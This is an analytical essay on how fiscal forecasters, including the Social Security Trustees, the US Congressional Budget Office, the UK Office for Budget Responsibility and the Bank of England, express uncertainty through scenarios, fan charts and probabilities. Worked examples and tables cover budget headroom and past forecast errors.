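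The 28 misses in 29 forecasts were not independent, because all the forecasts were of the same number and each report started from assumptions similar to the last. The Trustees had also never assigned a probability to the range for a single input. Still, frequent misses are consistent with the actuaries' own simulations. In the 2023 study, using the low-cost or high-cost value for mortality moved the balance by about one standard deviation of the simulations that varied mortality alone. A range of one standard deviation on each side covers only about two-thirds of a bell curve, so we should expect it to miss fairly often.

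Kashin and colleagues wanted the agency to publish calibrated intervals, meaning that a 95 percent interval should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. They noted that nobody had systematically evaluated the simulations either. The simulations are centred on the intermediate scenario, so any bias in that scenario also biases them.

The actuaries had already answered an earlier op-ed by King and Soneji. Their reply (reproduced in Actuarial Eye, 2013) listed factual errors, including a chart that labelled five-year probabilities of death as one-year probabilities. It also said that the critics' results were "within the range of reasonable uncertainty" in the Trustees' report and should cause no alarm. But the Trustees' scenarios run from depletion within about fifteen years to no depletion at all, so nearly any alternative to the central case would fall within that range. The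 critics were arguing that the central case itself was wrong, and a wide range around it does not answer them. Meyerson reports that King and Soneji had estimated that their life expectancy projections would bring depletion forward by two years.

Charles Blahous, then one of the two public trustees, called the 2015 critique "unusually rigorous and thoughtful" in a column for the Mercatus Center. In the second part of his response, *The Social Security Trustees’ Projection Process*, he accepted the researchers' facts as essentially correct but disagreed with many of their interpretations.

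Another dispute concerned estimates of what a reform would do. The actuaries calculate these by comparing the projection under a proposal with the one under current law, and publish the difference without a range. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the critics' attempt to supply one. An error in the forecast of, say, fertility affects both projections, so much of it should cancel in the difference. Kashin, King and Soneji (2016), in *Scoring Social Security Proposals*, replied with a formula for the variance of the difference:

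V(C − B) = [1 + a(a − 2r)] × V(B)

B is the projection under current law and C the projection under the proposal. The ratio of C's standard deviation to B's is a, and the correlation between their errors is r. For a small reform, with a equal to 1 and r equal to 0.95, the standard deviation of C − B is about a third of B's. Kashin and colleagues estimated a at 3.5 and r at 0.51 from proposals since 2000, which makes the standard deviation of C − B about three times B's. Their estimate of a is probably too high, because much of the spread among proposals comes from differences in size rather than uncertainty about any one proposal. Their broader objection holds for large reforms, whose effects nobody has observed.

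The same question applies to Larsen and Dean's estimate that reallocating compute would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The delay may be more reliable than the date from either run of their model if both runs share the same errors, but less reliable if the policy changes how AI companies behave in ways the model doesn't cover.

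## The Congressional Budget Office and its baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that Congress created in 1974, publishes a baseline, which projects federal revenues, spending and deficits for the current year and the next ten. Like the Trustees' simulations, the baseline is conditional, because CBO assumes that tax and spending laws will generally stay as they are. In January 2001 CBO projected a total surplus of $5.6 trillion for 2002 through 2011, in a report that included a fan chart. Congress cut taxes that June, and the budget was in deficit in every one of those ten years.

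### A forecast of the economy and an assumption about the law

CBO's baselines combine its best judgement about growth, inflation and interest rates with rules about policy, which it applies whether or not anyone expects them to hold. CBO (2012) therefore describes its baselines as "not intended as a forecast of future outcomes".

Congress needs such rules because it uses the baseline to measure what bills would cost. The cost of a tax cut is the difference between the budget with it and without it. If the baseline already included the tax cut, the bill would appear to cost nothing.

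The rules can also put the baseline far from the most likely outcome, as *Baseline Budget Projections* (Labonte 2005), a Congressional Research Service report, shows. In 2005 CBO had to assume that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 would expire on schedule and that the spending Congress sets each year would grow only with inflation. It also left out future spending on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. On these assumptions, it projected a surplus of $141 billion in 2015. Labonte kept CBO's economic forecast but extended the tax cuts, held the spending Congress sets each year constant as a share of the economy, and added war spending. This changed the 2015 projection to a deficit of $773 billion.

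Readers often miss that the baseline is conditional. Labonte gives the example of headlines announcing that CBO predicts the national debt will be paid off by 2008. Even Lansing (2001), in *Uncertainties in Projecting Federal Budget Surpluses*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used the language of a forecast, writing that according to the baseline the government "will accumulate $5.6 trillion in total surpluses".

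CBO's own wording made it easier to mistake the baseline for a forecast. In January 2001 CBO called the outlook "bright" and described the baseline as the midrange of possible outcomes if policies did not change. Without the condition about policies, this would describe a median forecast.

### The fan chart of January 2001

CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, published on 31 January 2001, projected surpluses rising from $313 billion in 2002 to $889 billion in 2011. These projections depended heavily on productivity growth. Output per hour had grown about 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1995 and 2.9 percent a year from 1996 to 2000. CBO assumed it would keep growing about 2.7 percent a year, and warned that the evidence for this covered only a few years.

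The fan chart appeared in the report's summary and again in a chapter on uncertainty, where CBO wrote that a fan of probabilities describes the outlook better than a single row of numbers. CBO's *Uncertainties in Projecting Budget Surpluses* (2001), a supplement published in February, explains the method. CBO took its projections since 1981, removed the estimated effects of laws that Congress passed afterwards, and compared the results with what happened. It then modelled the errors with a simple equation:

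U(h) = U(h − 1) + ε(h)

U(h) is the error h years after the year of the projection, as a percentage of revenues, and ε(h) is a new random shock. An early error therefore carries over into every later year. The standard deviation was 3.6 percent of revenues for the first error and 5.1 percentage points for each later shock. CBO simulated 8,000 paths, added the interest on any extra debt, and calculated percentiles from the results.

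The table gives the edges of the chart's 90 percent band in billions of dollars. The last column is an estimate from CBO's published percentiles.

| Fiscal year | 5th percentile | Baseline | 95th percentile | Chance of a deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 69 | 313 | 556 | 2% |
| 2003 | 26 | 359 | 695 | 4% |
| 2004 | −21 | 397 | 820 | 6% |
| 2005 | −76 | 433 | 951 | 8% |
| 2006 | −92 | 505 | 1,131 | 8% |

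These chances were probably too low even on the chart's own terms. After five years, the model's errors have a standard deviation of √(3.6² + 5 × 5.1²), or about 12 percent of revenues. The root mean square of CBO's actual five-year errors was 16.5 percent. The difference arises partly because past errors tended to grow slightly from year to year, while the equation only carries them forward. CBO acknowledged that this simplification made the fan narrower.

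The historical record was also short, covering only one full recession and no year with inflation above 7 percent. A year later, CBO calculated that allowing for the economy's volatility since the Second World War would make the fan about a third wider by the fifth year. That would have raised the chance of a deficit in 2006 from 8 to about 15 percent.

The chart also stopped at 2006, because CBO had been making ten-year projections only since 1992 and could not yet assess their accuracy. About 64 percent of the $5.6 trillion projected surplus fell after 2006, so the most quoted number in the report had no probability range.

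It did have two named scenarios. In the optimistic one, productivity grew 3.2 percent a year, health spending grew more slowly and the ten-year surplus was $8.9 trillion. In the pessimistic one, productivity growth fell back to 1.5 percent, health spending grew faster and the surplus was $1.6 trillion. CBO gave neither scenario a probability, but the fan chart shows roughly where each fell in the distribution for 2006. The pessimistic surplus that year, $152 billion, was at about the 17th percentile, and the optimistic one, $797 billion, was at about the 79th. Neither scenario was extreme, although their ten-year surpluses differed by more than $7 trillion.

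### The tax-cut debate

Many lawmakers had promised not to touch Social Security surpluses, so they treated the on-budget surplus, which leaves out Social Security and the Postal Service, as the limit for tax cuts and new spending. In its central case, CBO projected an on-budget surplus of $3.1 trillion over ten years. The tax cut of June 2001 fitted easily within that amount, since the estimate Congress had when it voted was that the cut would reduce revenues by about $1.2 trillion. In CBO's pessimistic scenario, the on-budget account had a ten-year deficit of $525 billion before any tax cut.

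Critics of the surplus figure used the pessimistic scenario. *Surpluses or Deficits?* (2001), published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, six days after CBO's report, pointed out that under it a $2.7 trillion surplus outside Social Security and Medicare would become a $0.6 trillion deficit. Senate Democrats plotted the scenario $4 trillion below the baseline in a chart titled *What if Surplus Estimates are Wrong?* The scenario may have been easier to use than the fan because, unlike the fan, it gave a ten-year total.

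The Senate Budget Committee's bulletin, the *Informed Budgeteer*, reminded readers on 5 February 2001 that the baseline was a neutral benchmark and not a prediction, but then reported that surpluses "continue to grow".

The fan chart could have been used to answer a more useful question: how likely the tax cut was to use up the surplus. Labonte later calculated from the 2001 distribution that the chance of an on-budget deficit in 2006 was 20 percent even without new laws, and 45 percent with all the legislation of 2001. Lawmakers who had promised to protect the Social Security surplus were therefore accepting almost even odds of breaking that promise within five years, although the central case showed ample room.

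### How much of the miss came from new laws

By January 2002 the projected ten-year surplus had fallen from $5.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, and CBO attributed about 60 percent of the drop to legislation. By 2005 the projection was a deficit of $2.6 trillion. In a final accounting, CBO (2011) put the ten-year deficit at $6.2 trillion, which was $11.8 trillion worse than the original projection. New laws accounted for $8.5 trillion of the difference, or 72 percent, and the economy and estimating errors accounted for the other $3.3 trillion.

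The proportions varied greatly from year to year. The table is in billions of dollars, and the 2011 balance was still a projection. The last column shows where the outcome would have fallen in the 2001 fan if only the economy and estimating errors had changed the balance.

| Fiscal year | Projected | New laws | Economy and estimating errors | Actual | Percentile without new laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
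| 2002 | 313 | −150 | −321 | −158 | 2nd |
| 2003 | 359 | −364 | −372 | −378 | 3rd |
| 2004 | 397 | −520 | −290 | −413 | 13th |
| 2005 | 433 | −542 | −209 | −318 | 25th |
| 2006 | 505 | −633 | −120 | −248 | 38th |
| 2009 | 710 | −1,413 | −710 | −1,413 | Beyond the chart |
| 2011 | 889 | −1,652 | −636 | −1,399 | Beyond the chart |
| Total, 2002–2011 | 5,610 | −8,520 | −3,329 | −6,239 | Beyond the chart |

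In 2002 the economy and estimating errors caused about two-thirds of the forecast miss, enough on their own to eliminate the projected surplus. Labonte attributes a smaller part of this to the recession and most of it to tax revenues falling further than the weaker economy would explain. From 2004, new laws were the main cause of the miss.

The last column is a partial test of the chart. Without new laws, the balance would have been below the 90 percent band in 2002 and 2003 and well inside it by 2006. Two misses in five years are too many for a 90 percent band, but errors in neighbouring years are closely linked, so the two misses amount to one bad surprise. The actual balance, which includes the effects of new laws, was below the band in every year from 2002 to 2006. Even a perfectly calibrated chart would have misled anyone who took it to show the chance of a deficit, because it left out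 new laws, the largest cause of the deficits.

The pessimistic scenario was more accurate about the ten-year total than about the timing. Without new laws, the ten-year surplus would have been about $2.3 trillion, somewhat above the scenario's $1.6 trillion, despite two recessions and a financial crisis. But the scenario assumed the outlook would worsen gradually, with a surplus of $238 billion in 2002. The decline was sudden, and the economy and estimating errors alone would have produced a small deficit that year.

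CBO warned that its split was "only a very rough approximation". It recorded each law at its original estimated cost and counted later corrections as estimating errors. The 2008 bank rescue is therefore counted at $189 billion, although CBO had cut its estimate to $19 billion by 2011. Counting that correction as part of the law's cost would reduce the amount attributed to new laws by about $170 billion. The split also counts the 2009 stimulus, at more than $500 billion, as a policy change, although Congress passed it because of the recession.

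### The 2026 outlook

In its February 2026 outlook, CBO (2026) projects that the deficit will grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, and that federal debt will rise from 101 to 120 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). The economic forecast comes with ranges. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that each of these quantities will fall within the following limits:

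| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Growth of real GDP, 2026 | 0.5% to 3.9% |
| Unemployment rate, 2026 | 3.9% to 5.4% |
| Inflation, 2026 | 1.7% to 3.7% |
| Interest rate on 10-year Treasury notes, 2026 | 3.5% to 4.8% |
| Average yearly growth of nominal GDP, end of 2024 to end of 2036 | 2.7% to 5.1% |

If growth stayed at the top of the last range for those twelve years, the economy would be about 32 percent larger in dollar terms than if it stayed at the bottom. These ranges cover two-thirds of the probability, while the band in the 2001 chart covered 90 percent. For a bell curve, a two-thirds range is about 59 percent as wide as a 90 percent range, so the same uncertainty looks smaller.

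CBO also checks the accuracy of its past projections. According to OpenTheBooks, an advocacy group, a 2026 review found that revenue projections for 1983 to 2024 missed by 6 percent on average and were too high about as often as too low. An error of that size in 2026 revenues would be about $340 billion.

CBO still uses scenarios for the budget itself. In April, CBO (2026) published four scenarios in which the economy differs from its forecast in ways that increase the deficit. Each adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to a ten-year deficit of $24.4 trillion, an increase of at most 1.6 percent. For the longer term, CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy* presents six scenarios for the economy and two for the budget, alongside a baseline in which debt reaches 156 percent of GDP in 2055.

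CBO has also run its own simulations of Social Security's finances, but the think tank AEI's summary of the 2026 outlook gives only one year, 2032, for when the retirement fund will run out.

Policy moves the baseline more than the economic scenarios do. Since January 2025, the July 2025 tax and spending law has added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits, and higher tariffs have taken off $3.0 trillion. Each of the four economic scenarios has less than a seventh of the effect of the tariffs. The tariff figure assumed that trade policy would stay as it was on 20 November 2025. After a Supreme Court ruling on tariffs, CBO had to explain how the decision affected its projections.

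The baseline includes a small productivity gain from artificial intelligence. CBO (2026) lists the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. AEI's summary puts the boost at 0.1 percentage points a year, which would make the economy about 1 percent larger after ten years. A news report by Lawder and Cowan calls this "only a nominal GDP boost", using "nominal" to mean slight rather than unadjusted for inflation.

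In 2001, when computers were the new technology, CBO's two scenarios for productivity growth were 1.7 percentage points apart, 17 times the boost it now expects from AI. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think AGI could well arrive before 2028 and would expect a far larger effect. CBO based its 2001 ranges on past errors, but that method could not settle this disagreement because no past technology is comparable.

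### Manski's charge of incredible certitude

CBO also publishes a score for each bill, which is an estimate of how much the bill would change the deficit, normally over ten years. The economist Charles Manski argues in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) that these scores are far more precise than the evidence allows. He uses "incredible certitude" to describe conclusions that analysts state without doubt although they depend on assumptions nobody can support. CBO scores are his main example of "conventional certitude", a prediction that people generally accept as true but that may not be.

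In March 2010 CBO estimated that the health care legislation then before Congress would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter to the Speaker of the House gave no range, and the New York Times repeated the number without questioning it. For savings in the second decade, CBO's director gave "a broad range", between a quarter and a half of 1 percent of GDP, and explained that uncertainty made yearly figures meaningless so far ahead. Manski objects that the first ten years were uncertain too, since doctors and patients could change their behaviour soon after the law passed.

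Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, used different assumptions and calculated that the legislation would raise deficits by $562 billion. The two estimates were $700 billion apart and differed on whether the law would save money, yet both were presented as single numbers.

Manski proposes that CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill. If the budget process requires one number, CBO could choose a number between the two by convention. British government departments already have to give upper and lower bounds when they submit legislation to Parliament.

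CBO gives point estimates partly for legal reasons. Benjamin Page, a CBO analyst, wrote in 2005 that a cost estimate under the Congressional Budget Act must by its nature be a single number. Manski reads the act as allowing measures of uncertainty too, but CBO cannot change the scoring guidelines unless the budget committees and the White House budget office agree. Congress uses the scores to check whether bills comply with its budget rules, and if a bill's interval ran from a saving to a cost, it would be unclear whether the bill complied.

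Other reasons for not giving intervals concern the readers in Congress. Holtz-Eakin told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive them. Some economists doubt that legislators could use them, but Manski replies that most ordinary people make sensible probabilistic predictions when researchers ask for them. He takes more seriously the objection that Congress is a group of rivals, so better information might not lead to better decisions. The Tax Policy Center's *CBO Has No Idea What Repeal of the ACA Means*, a comment on CBO's score for repeal, predicted that lawmakers would get the precise number they demanded and "entirely ignore the warning" about its uncertainty.

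CBO could build its 2001 fan chart because it can compare each old baseline with the budget that followed. It can't calculate a range for scores the same way, because it said in its 2011 accounting that nobody can identify the actual effect of most laws on the budget, which leaves no record of errors to use. Manski's intervals would instead come from varying the assumptions, so each would be a pair of named scenarios without probabilities. If analysts moved every doubtful assumption in the same direction at once, the interval would be too wide, like the Trustees' low-cost to high-cost range.

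## The Office for Budget Responsibility and the margin against fiscal rules

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the UK government's official economic and fiscal forecasts since 2010. The government sets itself fiscal rules, such as balancing part of the budget by a certain year, and the OBR has to judge whether the government has a better than 50 percent chance of meeting them. Unlike CBO when it scores a bill, the OBR publishes the probability. In October 2026 the central forecast met the main rule by a margin, known as headroom, of £15 billion, in a budget with about £1.5 trillion of receipts. The OBR put the chance of meeting the rule at 56 percent, but most of the public debate was about the headroom.

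### How the OBR makes its fan charts

The OBR explains in *Do you take a deliberately cautious view in your forecasts* that the 50 percent test leads it to aim for a central forecast with even odds on each side, so its central case is a median.

The OBR adopted fan charts, a format the Bank of England had made familiar, and based its first ones on the errors in past official forecasts, as CBO did in 2001. Each pair of shaded bands around the central forecast holds 20 percent of the probability. The OBR's *PSNB fan charts*, a note on public sector net borrowing, explains that the charts show how much uncertainty to expect if one believes, "rightly or wrongly", that past errors are a reasonable guide to future ones. It warns that they do not represent the OBR's view of specific risks.

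The OBR still makes its charts for growth and inflation this way. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, has a central forecast of about 3.5 percent for inflation in 2027. The chart shows a one-in-five chance of more than 4.5 percent and a similar chance of less than 2.5 percent. The OBR notes that the chart does not account for the current level of uncertainty, although a conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices volatile.

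For the main fiscal rule, the OBR runs stochastic simulations with random shocks typical of past ones (OBR, *Using stochastic simulations to produce fan charts*). The probability of meeting the rule is the share of runs that meet it. *Evaluating forecast uncertainty with stochastic simulations* (Steel, 2021) found that this method gave similar probabilities to the older one but wider distributions, which probably reflected the uncertainty better.

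Steel's simulations gave a 61 percent chance that the current budget would be in surplus in 2024–25 and a 54 percent chance that debt, excluding the Bank of England's, would fall as a share of GDP that year. Instead, borrowing was around 5 percent of GDP, far more than net investment, so the current budget was in deficit, and debt on that measure rose. Missing both is unsurprising at those odds, especially since the same shocks affect both measures.

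### Headroom in pounds and in odds

The main rule, which the government calls the fiscal mandate, requires a surplus on the current budget in 2029–30. Taxes and other receipts must cover day-to-day spending, and the government may borrow only to invest. The table shows the headroom in successive forecasts. The last column gives the typical error, which is the median gap between actual borrowing and past OBR forecasts made equally far ahead. The figures for March 2025 and the typical error for November come from Continuum Economics' *UK Budget Review*.

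| Forecast | Headroom in 2029–30 | Chance of meeting the rule | Typical past error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | £9.9 billion | 54% | – |
| November 2025 | £21.7 billion | 59% | Over £50 billion |
| March 2026 | £23.6 billion | No formal assessment | – |
| October 2026, before new policies | £12.5 billion | 55% | £34 billion |
| October 2026 | £14.5 billion | 56% | £34 billion |

Readers can convert pounds into odds from the fan chart. The OBR gives a 60 percent chance that the current budget in 2029–30 will lie between a deficit of about £70 billion and a surplus of about £100 billion. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve, its standard deviation is about £100 billion, and

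chance of meeting the rule = Φ(headroom ÷ £100 billion)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Headroom of £14.5 billion gives 56 percent, as the OBR found. The formula also gives 60 percent for £25 billion and 69 percent for £50 billion, close to the OBR's own statement that odds of 60 and 70 percent would need about £25 billion and £50 billion.

With no headroom, the chance of meeting the fiscal rule would be 50 percent, so the £14.5 billion of headroom raises it by only 6 percentage points. Each additional point costs about £2.5 billion a year in higher taxes or lower spending.

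Because the central forecast is so close to the limit, even a large change in the width of the fan changes the probability of meeting the rule by only a few percentage points. A median error of £34 billion would imply a standard deviation of about £50 billion, half the width of the simulated distribution, and the probability would then be 61 percent. The comparison is rough because the £34 billion refers to total borrowing.

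The same headroom can also give different probabilities of success under different rules. A second rule requires public sector net financial liabilities, a measure of debt that subtracts the government's financial assets, to be falling as a share of GDP in 2029–30. The headroom against this rule is £24 billion and the chance of meeting it is 54 percent, whereas a similar margin on the current budget would give about 60 percent. The headroom against the debt rule has not changed since November 2025, but the probability has risen from 52 percent, mainly because the target year is closer.

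The OBR says that large adverse shocks skew its distributions towards higher borrowing. Since its central forecast is a median, the mean outcome is probably worse than the £14.5 billion surplus it forecasts. The mean would matter to a government estimating its expected borrowing, while the median shows only whether the government is more likely than not to meet the rule.

### How ministers and the press read the margin

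In March 2025 the OBR forecast that, before new policies, there would be a deficit of £4.1 billion in the target year, compared with a surplus of £9.9 billion in its previous forecast. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cut planned spending, including welfare, and the forecast surplus returned to £9.9 billion. By the formula above, the change in policy raised the chance of meeting the rule from 48 to 54 percent.

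Reeves raised taxes in November 2025, and the headroom more than doubled, rising by about £12 billion to £22 billion. *Budget 25* (Brusnahan, 2025), a report for financial advisers, gave the new level as the increase, describing "a £22bn boost" to headroom. The chance of meeting the rule rose by 5 percentage points. *Chancellor holds the line in first ever non fiscal fiscal event* (ICAEW, 2026), published by an accountants' body in March 2026, credited the tax rises with sparing the chancellor another round of measures.

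The Treasury then treated a much smaller change as meaningful. A written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Fiscal Policy* said that headroom had grown from £21.7 billion to £23.6 billion, "meaning greater resilience against shocks". The extra £1.9 billion was worth less than one percentage point. Seven months later, headroom had fallen by that amount and another £7 billion.

In October 2026 the press reported three different figures for the fall in headroom. *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise* (Alencar, 2026) used a figure that matches the OBR's estimate of the fall between March and October before new policies. The forecast still showed a surplus of £12.5 billion, although "hole" suggests a shortfall. Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) said that the Middle East conflict had "slashed" headroom by more than £8 billion, which is roughly the change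 since March after new policies. The OBR itself reported a fall of £7 billion since its last formal assessment in November. *The icebergs ahead* (Freedman, 2026), a newsletter on the budget, said that the lower headroom meant protection against coming challenges "has been eroded". The probability of meeting the rule had fallen from 59 to 56 percent.

The OBR had tried to prevent this reading. In *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, the one-paragraph summary on the OBR's website, Hall-Strutt (2026) called the margin "small relative to risks around the forecast". Some readers did compare the margin with forecast errors. Continuum Economics, a research firm, told its clients in 2025 that the margin was only about two-fifths of the typical four-year error.

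Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that the fiscal rules make overreaction inevitable. Headroom is the small difference between two very large numbers, so a 1 percent error in forecast receipts is as large as the whole margin. Davies says each OBR report therefore reveals either a "war chest" or a "black hole". Governments struggle to cut running costs quickly, so they mostly adjust investment, which is inefficient to start and stop.

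Ministers have reason to care about small margins. They want to know whether the next forecast will still show a surplus in 2029–30, as well as whether there will be one, and forecasts move less than outcomes. Since the pandemic, the OBR has changed its forecast of borrowing three years ahead by £18 billion on average, before counting new policies. If these revisions follow a normal distribution centred on zero, headroom of £9.9 billion has about a 67 percent chance of remaining positive after the next one, compared with 74 percent for £14.5 billion and 83 percent for £21.7 billion. Extra headroom therefore reduces the risk of a forecast deficit more than the risk of an actual one.

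Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, blames the government for the thin margins. Davies quotes the reply that forecasts matter more when spending runs on "razor-thin margins". This fits Davies's argument, since random revisions force policy changes only if the margin is smaller than a typical revision. Chancellors since 2010 have kept an average margin of nearly £30 billion, about twice Healey's.

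### Policies that the odds take for granted

The OBR's probabilities, like CBO's baseline, assume the government's stated policies. For example, they assume that the government will reverse a temporary cut in fuel duty and let the tax rise with inflation from July 2027. If fuel duty stayed frozen instead, the headroom would be £10.2 billion, and the formula would give a 54 percent probability of meeting the rule.

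Larger assumptions concern public spending. Inflation since the government set departments' budgets has reduced their real value by £7 billion a year. In the final three years of the forecast, the government's spending totals imply real cuts of 2.6 percent a year in services outside priority areas such as health and defence. Avoiding those cuts would add £11 billion to spending in 2031–32.

Governments have often postponed plans of this kind. In the forecasts of October 2024 and March 2025, the current budget was expected to first reach surplus in 2027–28. In November 2025 the date moved to 2028–29, and in October 2026 to 2029–30, the target year. The OBR attributes similar delays in reducing borrowing to economic shocks, weak growth and the government's own choices. Its simulations can include the shocks, but a reader who wants to estimate the chance of an actual surplus has to judge separately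 how likely the government is to carry out its plans.

### Sensitivity tests and scenarios

A sensitivity test changes one input and holds the others fixed. The table gives the OBR's results for 2029–30. The last column shows how large each change must be to use up the £14.5 billion of headroom, assuming that the effects are proportional to the change.

| Change | Cost to the current budget | Change that would use up the headroom |
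|---|---|---|
| Growth of nominal GDP 0.1 percentage points lower | £5 billion | 0.3 points |
| Taxes 1 percentage point lower as a share of the economy | £35 billion | 0.4 points |
| Interest rates 1 percentage point higher | £13 billion | 1.1 points |
| Inflation 1 percentage point higher (effect on index-linked debt only) | £9 billion | 1.6 points |

A reader can learn from these figures, unlike the 56 percent, what to watch. For instance, the yield on ten-year government bonds had varied between about 4.5 and 5.5 percent since March, and a rise from the bottom to the top of that range would almost eliminate the headroom on its own.

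The forecast is most sensitive to productivity. In November 2025 the OBR estimated that if productivity grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster than in its central forecast, borrowing in 2030–31 would be around £50 billion lower. If it grew 0.5 points slower, borrowing would be around £40 billion higher. The central forecast now includes a boost from AI of 0.2 points a year by the medium term, twice the figure in CBO's baseline, and the OBR calls its scale and timing highly uncertain. Scaling down the November estimate proportionally, removing the AI boost would add about £16 billion to borrowing in 2030–31. The effect in the target year would be somewhat smaller, but still roughly as large as the entire headroom.

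In October 2026 the OBR also modelled two named scenarios for energy prices. In the "severe shock", oil peaks at around $115 a barrel and inflation reaches about 6 percent in 2027. In the "orderly recovery", prices fall quickly. The OBR estimated the severe shock in layers:

| Layer of the severe shock | Effect on borrowing |
|---|---|
| Higher energy prices alone | +£7 billion in 2027–28, +£4 billion in 2031–32 |
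| Higher interest rates | +£11 billion a year on average |
| Higher wages and prices in response | Down by a growing amount, reaching −£13 billion in 2031–32 |
| All three together | Up to +£17 billion in 2027–28, +£6 billion in 2031–32 |

Higher wages raise more tax and so reduce borrowing, because the government has frozen the thresholds at which people start paying higher rates of income tax. A fan chart could not show that part of an inflation shock helps the public finances, or that the benefit arrives years after the cost. The OBR also calculated that departments would need another £13 billion to maintain the real value of their budgets. It left this amount out of the total because any increase would be a political choice.

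The label "severe" makes the scenario sound less likely than it was. The OBR set the near-term prices one standard deviation above the path implied by futures markets, using option prices to measure the spread. On a bell curve, the chance of prices exceeding that level is about one in six. The central path also used August prices, and oil and gas futures had risen by the time the OBR finished the report. The OBR could have corrected the impression by publishing the approximate probability next to the label.

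The OBR uses scenarios for its 50-year projections. In the baseline of its July 2026 report, government debt starts on an unsustainable path in the 2040s. That baseline assumes the government will turn a deficit before interest payments of 1.4 percent of GDP in 2025–26 into a surplus of 1.5 percent by 2030–31. If the deficit instead stays at 1.4 percent, the unsustainable path begins in the early 2030s.

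A forecast based on a single smooth path can be biased, as in the case of state pensions. Under the "triple lock", pensions rise each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5 percent. If prices and earnings both grow 3 percent a year for two years, pensions keep pace with earnings. But if inflation is 5 percent and earnings growth 1 percent in the first year, and the reverse in the second, pensions rise by about 10 percent while earnings rise by 6. Prices and earnings have the same average growth rates in both cases. A central case with steady growth therefore understates the cost, much as running a takeoff model with every input at its median can miss the median outcome.

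The government plans to replace the triple lock in April 2030 with a version that removes this ratchet. The OBR provisionally estimates that the change would lower debt in 2075–76 by about 25 percent of GDP. For this estimate, the OBR assumes that the next 50 years resemble the previous 35, including in their volatility.

### Forecast evaluations, criticism and the changes of 2026

The OBR reviewed its methods in *Presenting uncertainty in our forecasts*. It found that inflation had often turned out somewhat higher than even its high-inflation scenarios, and concluded that it should have used more extreme assumptions. It decided to keep its fan charts but to explore simulations for periods when a shock lies outside past experience. It also planned to choose future scenarios using past volatility, market information and judgement. The energy scenarios of October 2026 use market information,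 as planned, but their assumption of one standard deviation is not very extreme.

In its *Forecast evaluation report* (June 2026), the OBR tested the scenarios it had used for the pandemic and for the rise in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It described its analysis of risk there as "at least as important" to policymakers as the central forecast. Cuthbert (2013) went further in *Missing the Risk*, arguing that the central forecast was of relatively little interest and that the OBR should put much less effort into it. The OBR cannot go that far, because the law requires it to say whether the government is likely to meet its mandate. In the foreword to its October 2026 outlook, it says that the rule forces it to produce "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes".

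The Treasury Committee began an inquiry into the OBR in December 2025, after the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned because outsiders had obtained the November forecast before its release. The committee's report, *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), has a section on headroom and the fiscal rules. In its summary, *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026), the committee rejects fundamental reform and warns policymakers against blaming the forecaster for difficult decisions.

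The OBR kept its three formats in 2026, but the process around them changed. It formally assessed the government against the rules only once, in October, so the March forecast had no official verdict. The target year moved from the fourth year of the forecast to the third, where errors are smaller. At the Treasury's request, the OBR also sent ministers a single forecast before they settled their policies, instead of several interim versions. Each change reduces the number or size of the movements in headroom that the government can react to.

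The Treasury Committee also recommended an additional ten-year forecast, so that governments could show the later benefits of investment. It noted evidence that forecasts become more uncertain further ahead. The government would still apply its rules to the five-year forecast. People may quote the longer forecast without a range, as happened with CBO's projected ten-year surplus in 2001.

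## The Bank of England moves from fan charts to scenarios

The OBR took the fan chart from the Bank of England, which drew its first one in 1996. In April 2026 the Bank instead published three named scenarios with no central forecast. By July it had returned to a central forecast for the same quantity, with a fan chart and two scenarios around it.

That quantity is inflation, which the government wants the Bank to keep at 2 percent. The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) vote on Bank Rate, the main UK interest rate. A change in Bank Rate can take two years to have its full effect on prices, so the members have to act on forecasts.

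### The fan chart of 1996

From 1993 the Bank published its inflation forecast as a line with a blue band around it. It drew the edges by adding and subtracting the average size of its errors over the previous ten years, so inflation would normally fall inside the band just over half the time. In *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 article for the Bank's quarterly bulletin, Britton, Fisher and Whitley explained that readers often mistook the edges for upper and lower limits, and that they concentrated on the line and gave too much importance to small changes in it.

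The fan chart that replaced it in February 1996 showed a probability distribution for inflation in each future quarter in shades of red. The darkest strip included the most likely value but held only 10 percent of the probability. Each pair of lighter strips added another 10 percent, until the fan covered 90 percent. The forecast assumed that UK short-term interest rates would not change.

The Bank needed three numbers to draw the distribution. The centre was the mode. The width started from the errors of the past ten years, and the Bank adjusted it if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past. The third number, the skew, measured how far the risks leaned to one side. The Bank joined two halves of bell curves with different spreads at the mode, which gives

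mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ_above − σ_below)

where σ_above and σ_below are the spreads on either side. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2 percent, with a spread of 1 point below it and 2 points above it:

| Measure | Inflation |
|---|---|
| Mode, which the Bank used as its central projection | 2.0% |
| Median | 2.6% |
| Mean | 2.8% |
| 90 percent band drawn by the Bank's rule | 0.4% to 5.3% |
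| 90 percent band with 5 percent of the probability on each side | 0.6% to 5.6% |

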